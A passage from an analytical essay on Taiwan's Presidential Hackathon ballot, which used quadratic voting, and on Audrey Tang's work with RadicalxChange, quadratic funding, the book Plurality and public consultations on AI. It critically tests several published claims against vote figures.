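| 2022 | No. 10, "Where are you running to?" | 103 | Shortlisted |
| 2022 | No. 50, directions to air-raid shelters | 101 | Winner |
| 2023 | No. 80, a recycling machine for cards | 3,346 | Not shortlisted |
| 2023 | No. 124, shared data on serious road accidents | 178 | Winner |
| 2024 | No. 9, disaster response | 2,178 | Not shortlisted |
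| 2024 | No. 103, forest education for all ages | 141 | Shortlisted |

The Presidential Hackathon published its shortlists in *2022 總統盃黑客松_初審入選前 20 強團隊* (2022), *2023 總統盃黑客松_初審入選前 20 強團隊* (2023) and *2024 總統盃黑客松_初審入選前 20 強團隊* (2024). No. 184 in 2022 is the clearest case of a shortlist departing from the public vote. It led the ballot, so it should have received the highest public score under any sensible conversion of votes to scores, but it missed the shortlist of 20. No. 50, with 44 supporters, won one of the five trophies.

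Large blocs of votes evidently did not guarantee success in 2020. None of the five leading marine projects won or made the Presidential Hackathon's list of 16 honourable mentions, though the list does include No. 70, the weather-station project with 134 votes. The electricity cluster did better. No. 188, which used smart-meter data to advise households on their consumption, was among the winners, and No. 149 received an honourable mention.

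The effect of a big lead also depends on how the organisers turn votes into a score. The rules for 2021 and 2026 do not give the method. In 2024, No. 9 came seventh in the ballot. It would have received only 14 percent of the public marks if the organisers scaled every total to the leader's 15,082 votes, but about 96 percent if they used the ranking. Under the first method, every other project would have lost most of its public score because of the successful campaign for No. 65.

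The wishing pool may explain some of the surprises. No. 10 in 2022 had 103 votes, but its title is almost the same as that of a wish on the Presidential Hackathon's list of outstanding wishes that year, so it may have earned a bonus that made up for the low count. No. 194, on home care workers, has the same title as another wish on that list and had 586 votes, but the judges left it off the shortlist.

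## From RadicalxChange to Plurality, 2019 to 2026

By June 2019, within weeks of the first public ballot in the Presidential Hackathon, Audrey Tang had accepted an unpaid seat on the board of the RadicalxChange Foundation, alongside Glen Weyl, Vitalik Buterin and Danielle Allen. Over the next few years, supporters of the movement could cite Taiwan as an example of a national government using its ideas, while Tang gained new methods to try and an audience abroad through the movement.

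### A minister on the board

Weyl invited Tang to join the board some time after the call of November 2018. In the 2021 conversation on archive.tw, Tang recalled being surprised and checking with the civil service authorities, who had never dealt with a minister on the board of an international non-profit. It took a while to work out which rules would have to change, but none did, because the authorities interpreted the existing permission to serve on domestic boards as covering international ones too.

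Tang and Peng gave a different account in 2019. They wrote that civil servants could not hold posts in foreign non-profits until October 2018, when the Ministry of Civil Service lifted the restriction. After that, any civil servant with prior permission could join an international organisation working on social innovation. Tang and Peng said they had pushed for the change.

The two versions agree if the ministry lifted the restriction by reinterpreting the rule. The October 2018 date is harder to reconcile because it falls a month before Tang's first recorded call with Weyl, so the change can hardly have been a response to the invitation. Perhaps Tang won the general change first and later had to check whether it applied to a cabinet minister. Tang made use of the change, and by 2021 sat on the boards of seven international organisations.

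Tang called the role at RadicalxChange "purely advisory", which meant making suggestions and never casting a negative vote. The board used quadratic voting and did the sums in a spreadsheet. Archive.tw's *Jennifer Morone visits* (2019) records Tang speaking approvingly in July 2019 of "double ratification", in which the directors first decide by quadratic vote and then all vote formally for the winning option. The formal vote matters where a board's formal rules give each director one equal vote, because the quadratic result then has force only if everyone agrees to follow it.

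Tang's advisory seat makes it less likely that a minister was running a private foundation, but promoting the same voting method from both posts was still a conflict of interest. Tang was open about the overlap, and once described the foundation as "like a second diplomacy unit of Taiwan". Such a unit is a considerable asset for a country that few states formally recognise. Tang spoke of sharing the hackathon's voting method with legislators in Colorado and with the Digital Future Society in Spain. In autumn 2019 Tang presented the movement to software developers in a session of just over two hours at Devcon 5, the Ethereum community's conference.

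Tang saw blockchain communities as a place to try out new mechanisms before governments used them, much as g0v's vTaiwan project had tried out forms of consultation before the official Join platform. Tang once said that the Ethereum community had invented quadratic voting as well as tested it, but this cannot be right, because Lalley and Weyl's 2014 paper predates the Ethereum network. The claim is closer to the truth for quadratic funding, which Buterin helped to design.

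### The Taipei chapter and the ideas of Sun Yat-sen

Yahsin Huang, who founded RadicalxChange's Taipei chapter, also helped organise the city's Ethereum meetups, according to RadicalxChange Taipei's *Blockchain Governance and Internet Governance* (2021). The audiences also overlapped. When Buterin came to a chapter evening in July 2019, most of the people there worked on blockchains, and Tang thought many had come only to see Buterin.

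The next day Tang met Jennifer Morone, an artist working for the foundation, at the Social Innovation Lab, a government centre in the former air force headquarters. Tang suggested that the movement could use the building as a base and invited Morone to a g0v hackathon there that Saturday. The chapter was still meeting in the building in February 2021, when an Ethereum Foundation engineer and the head of a digital property company gave talks. Tang described its members as people who cared more about blockchains as tools of government than as money, and joked that they might want to replace the central government instead of the central bank.

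In December 2021 the foundation and the team behind g0v's hackathons held an "unconference" in Taipei, where attendees set the agenda on the day. RadicalxChange (2021) expected civic programmers from Taiwan, Japan and Korea, as well as the American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of a US embassy. One topic attendees had proposed was "Georgism in the 21st Century".

Georgism is named after Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist who wanted to tax the value of land. Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Republic of China, adapted the idea so that landowners would declare what their land was worth, and the state could either tax it at that value or buy it. *Radical Markets* proposes a similar system for assets in general, called a "common ownership self-assessed tax". Owners declare a price, pay a yearly tax on it and must sell to anyone who offers that price. With a tax of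 2 percent, an owner who values her shop at 100 but declares 50 saves 1 a year in tax and risks having to sell the shop for half of what it is worth to her.

The Chinese version of Tang and Peng's article used Sun's phrases for taxing and buying at the declared price. At the July evening, Tang noticed that the audience responded whenever Sun's photograph appeared. Tang later said that Taiwan had been running on George's idea for about 110 years and did not need to be persuaded of it. Tang's claim holds for Sun's prestige and for land taxation, but Sun gave the right to buy to the state, while Weyl and Posner would give it to any private buyer. The shared vocabulary made the American proposal sound more familiar in Taiwan than it was. The government adopted the movement's voting rule for the hackathon, but there is no sign that it adopted the tax.

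### A funding round beside the hackathon

In June 2023 Tang, by then minister of digital affairs, met a delegation from the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Ethereum Foundation*, the two sides had already run a quadratic funding round with participants in the Presidential Hackathon. One of the organisers said that they could not fund the contest directly, so they ran the round separately. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the round's date, its donors or how much it paid out. Tang said that the experiment had "really helped legitimizing" quadratic funding, but published results are hard to find, so the claim is difficult to check.

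The round used software called minimal anti-collusion infrastructure, or MACI, which is meant to make bribery pointless. Each participant signs ballots with a digital key and can secretly replace the key at any time. Ballots signed with the old key then stop counting. Someone who buys a vote cannot know whether it counts, even after watching it being cast, because the voter may have changed keys beforehand. A visitor from the foundation argued in the transcript on archive.tw (2023) that quadratic voting needs this protection more than ordinary voting does, and Tang agreed that the quadratic rule encourages collusion. In the hackathon, for example, a voter who sells one vote gives up only 1 of 99 points and keeps nearly all her influence for the projects she likes, so she might sell that vote for very little.

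MACI would also make it harder to enforce the vote-trading deals that were possible in the hackathon, because a screenshot of a ballot would no longer prove how someone had voted. It would not stop colleagues from coordinating if they all wanted the same projects to win, since they would not need proof from one another. Tang did not regard that as a fault, and said that grassroots organisation was something "we want to have anyway".

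Tang said the public ballot counted for only about 12 percent of the hackathon score because of the fear of collusion. Tang hoped that with better protection against collusion, the share could rise year by year to about half, as had happened with participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and that the method could then spread to government purchasing. Three years later, the ballot still counted for 12 percent under the 2026 rules.

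Quadratic funding grew for a time. The Ministry of Digital Affairs worked with three Taiwanese crowdfunding sites on a 2023 programme that supported socially useful digital services, according to its announcement, *The cooperative quadratic funding platforms of "Innovations Benefit Society"*. The public made more than 7,700 contributions, the sites raised about NT$9.5 million, and companies and foundations gave over NT$12 million, according to a ministry progress report. These totals show participation but not which projects gained from the formula.

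In December 2023, g0v members and two blockchain groups held a much smaller round. Gitcoin's *gov0/FAB DAO/dao0 Live Rround* (2023) shows 24 donors, 14 projects and a matching fund of about $3,000. Donors gave $5,137, roughly 90 percent of which went to a project offering mouse-shaped hats. Quadratic funding is supposed to detect broad support, and 24 donors are too few for that.

### From markets to communities

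*Radical Markets* starts from individuals who privately know what they want, and looks for prices that will lead them to reveal it. Lalley and Weyl's efficiency proof likewise assumes independent voters with private preferences. The hackathon's marine and electricity clusters do not fit this model, because their supporters seem to have voted as groups.

In *Why I Am Not a Market Radical*, Weyl criticised the outlook of his own book, objecting to designing institutions for isolated individuals as if their communities did not matter. The change had already begun by October 2019. Tang's slides for a talk that month, *RadicalxChange @ TEDxWeekend Taipei*, still promoted self-assessed prices, but they also stated that "we are social creatures" and that nobody's data concerns only one person. By 2022 Weyl called his new position pluralism, which *Why I Am a Pluralist* describes as a philosophy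 that values diverse social groups and cooperation between them.

*Decentralized Society*, the 2022 paper by Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, tried to turn this into software. Universities, employers, clubs and other bodies would issue digital tokens recording a person's degrees, jobs or memberships. The tokens were called "soulbound" because the holder could not sell or transfer them. This was a marked change of direction for authors whose earlier work had looked for ways to put more things up for sale. Tang told the Ethereum delegation that the paper's quotation from the *Dao De Jing* was Tang's contribution.

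Such records would provide the information needed to discount the votes of connected people. If everyone spent the same number of points, a full discount would give a connected group of 100 as much influence as ten unconnected people.

Tang tried a version of this in 2023 at Zuzalu, a temporary community that Buterin had set up in Montenegro. To vote online on which sessions to hold, Tang connected an Ethereum wallet and named a camp to be counted in. The software then deducted some of Tang's votes because of overlaps with others in that camp. This showed that the calculation works, although a voter who wanted full weight could presumably have named a different camp.

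A rule that cuts the influence of people who belong to the same association also seems at odds with Tang's remarks welcoming grassroots organisation. A pluralist can answer that the rule favours support that crosses group boundaries, so a hackathon project backed by 50 coastguards and 50 foresters would beat one backed by 100 coastguards. Whether that is fair depends on the project. A plan for safety at sea may matter a great deal to coastguards and hardly at all to anyone else, and quadratic voting was originally designed to measure that kind of intensity.

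The new outlook reached the Taiwanese government quickly. Tang's ministry had a Plurality section, and its head travelled to Japan with a colleague in April 2023 to attend Plurality Tokyo, as 李 and 黃 (2023) reported in *數位發展部於日本參加 web3 相關研討會活動出國報告*.

### The book and its account of Taiwan

*Plurality* came out in the spring of 2024, around the time Tang left the ministry. Weyl and Tang wrote it with a community of contributors and gave up their copyright. The text is on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Anyone can propose a change, but somebody has to accept or refuse each proposal.

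The authors define plurality as technology for collaboration across social difference. They argue that digital technology threatens democracy in two ways: social media and cryptography can break down the social fabric, while machine learning and connected devices make it easier for a few people to watch and steer everyone else. As a remedy, they propose that democratic governments build their own digital public services. Taiwan is their leading example in the extracts Josh Kramer chose for *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*.

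Quadratic voting has a smaller place in the book than it had in *Radical Markets*, as one of many tools, alongside systems that look for statements on which opposing groups agree. The book describes the Presidential Hackathon favourably and suggests that quadratic voting makes it likely that everyone will have supported at least one winner. The 2020 figures do not support this. Of the five winners, the smart-meter project had at most 759 supporters. Two others received 292 and 234 votes, and cannot have had more supporters than votes. No project had more than 970 supporters. Even if no voter backed more than one winner, the five had at most about 3,200 supporters among 9,536 voters, or roughly a third. The claim would be more plausible for the shortlist of 20, but the judges mostly decided that as well.

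The book is open to the obvious objection that Tang and Weyl are assessing their own work. Tang ran or helped build many of the Taiwanese projects it praises, and Weyl promoted the voting rule. They disclose their involvement, for example in a note saying that one of them led an early g0v project, but readers still need a way to check the success stories. The book reports that vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues and that 80 percent of them, or about 22, led to legislative action. The percentage does not show how many of those laws the government would have passed anyway, or whether they followed participants' recommendations.

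The same problem affects other accounts of the collaborators' work. Tang's website attributes a rise in public trust in government, from single digits to over 70 percent, to innovations such as a live map of face-mask supplies. Taiwan's change of governing party in 2016 or its unusually successful first year of the pandemic could explain much of the rise. The Wilson Center's biographical page, *Glen Weyl*, calls quadratic voting part of the "gold standard for democratic innovation" without citing an evaluation. Even Kramer's introduction comes from a sympathetic source, because Weyl sits on the advisory board of the organisation that published it.

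The authors can reply that an open book is easier for readers to correct than a printed one. That helps with mistakes in the text, but it is a poor substitute for an outside evaluation, which would need individual ballots, judges' scores and a comparison with another voting method.

The book also presents g0v's regular hackathons as a foundation of Taiwan's digital democracy. *Transforming Systems* (Yeh, 2024), a talk about the difficulties of Taiwan's open-source groups, reports that the hackathons had run every two months for about a decade but stopped in April 2024 for lack of funding. One of the main institutions in a system promoted as a model for other countries therefore had no lasting source of funding.

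### Consultations on AI

When Tang's ministry consulted the public about AI in 2023, it held workshops in Taipei and Tainan and used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they respond to one another's statements. Tang explained in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute* that staff then used the workshop transcripts to help align TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, with principles drawn from what participants had said. The consultation does not appear to have used quadratic voting.

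Quadratic voting does not feature in Tang's account of a later assembly on fraudulent deepfake advertisements either. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers by lottery to match the population. The members deliberated in 44 online rooms, and 85 percent of them agreed on measures that included making platforms liable for losses. A lottery addresses the hackathon's weakest point, because an agency cannot get its staff selected by emailing them. But it reaches far fewer people than an open ballot, and the assembly's results show how many members agree on a measure, not how strongly they feel about it.

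### After the ministry

Tang left the cabinet in 2024 and became Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large. After the book tour, Tang became a fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group on the governance of technology. By 2026 Tang was also a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and was advising the Ethereum Foundation on plurality. One version of Tang's online list of positions includes a seat on the RadicalxChange board but another does not, so it is unclear whether the 2019 arrangement still holds.

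The working relationship continued in any case. RadicalxChange's president, Matt Prewitt, introduced Tang as "a leader of RadicalxChange" in a podcast interview that the foundation released to accompany *Good Enough Ancestor*, a short documentary about Tang. The film appeared through *Combinations*, an online magazine that the foundation was promoting. Weyl has also founded the Plurality Institute and, inside Microsoft Research, the Plural Technology Collaboratory, according to the Wilson Center's *Conversation With Audrey Tang*.

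Tang has moved further from the market designs that began the collaboration. Tang and Caroline Green at Oxford have proposed "Civic AI", in which many small AI systems would each serve one community and shut down when their work is done. Tang is also combining Plurality with the ideas of Patrick Deneen, an American critic of liberalism who argues that it isolates people. Tang calls the result "techno-communitarianism".
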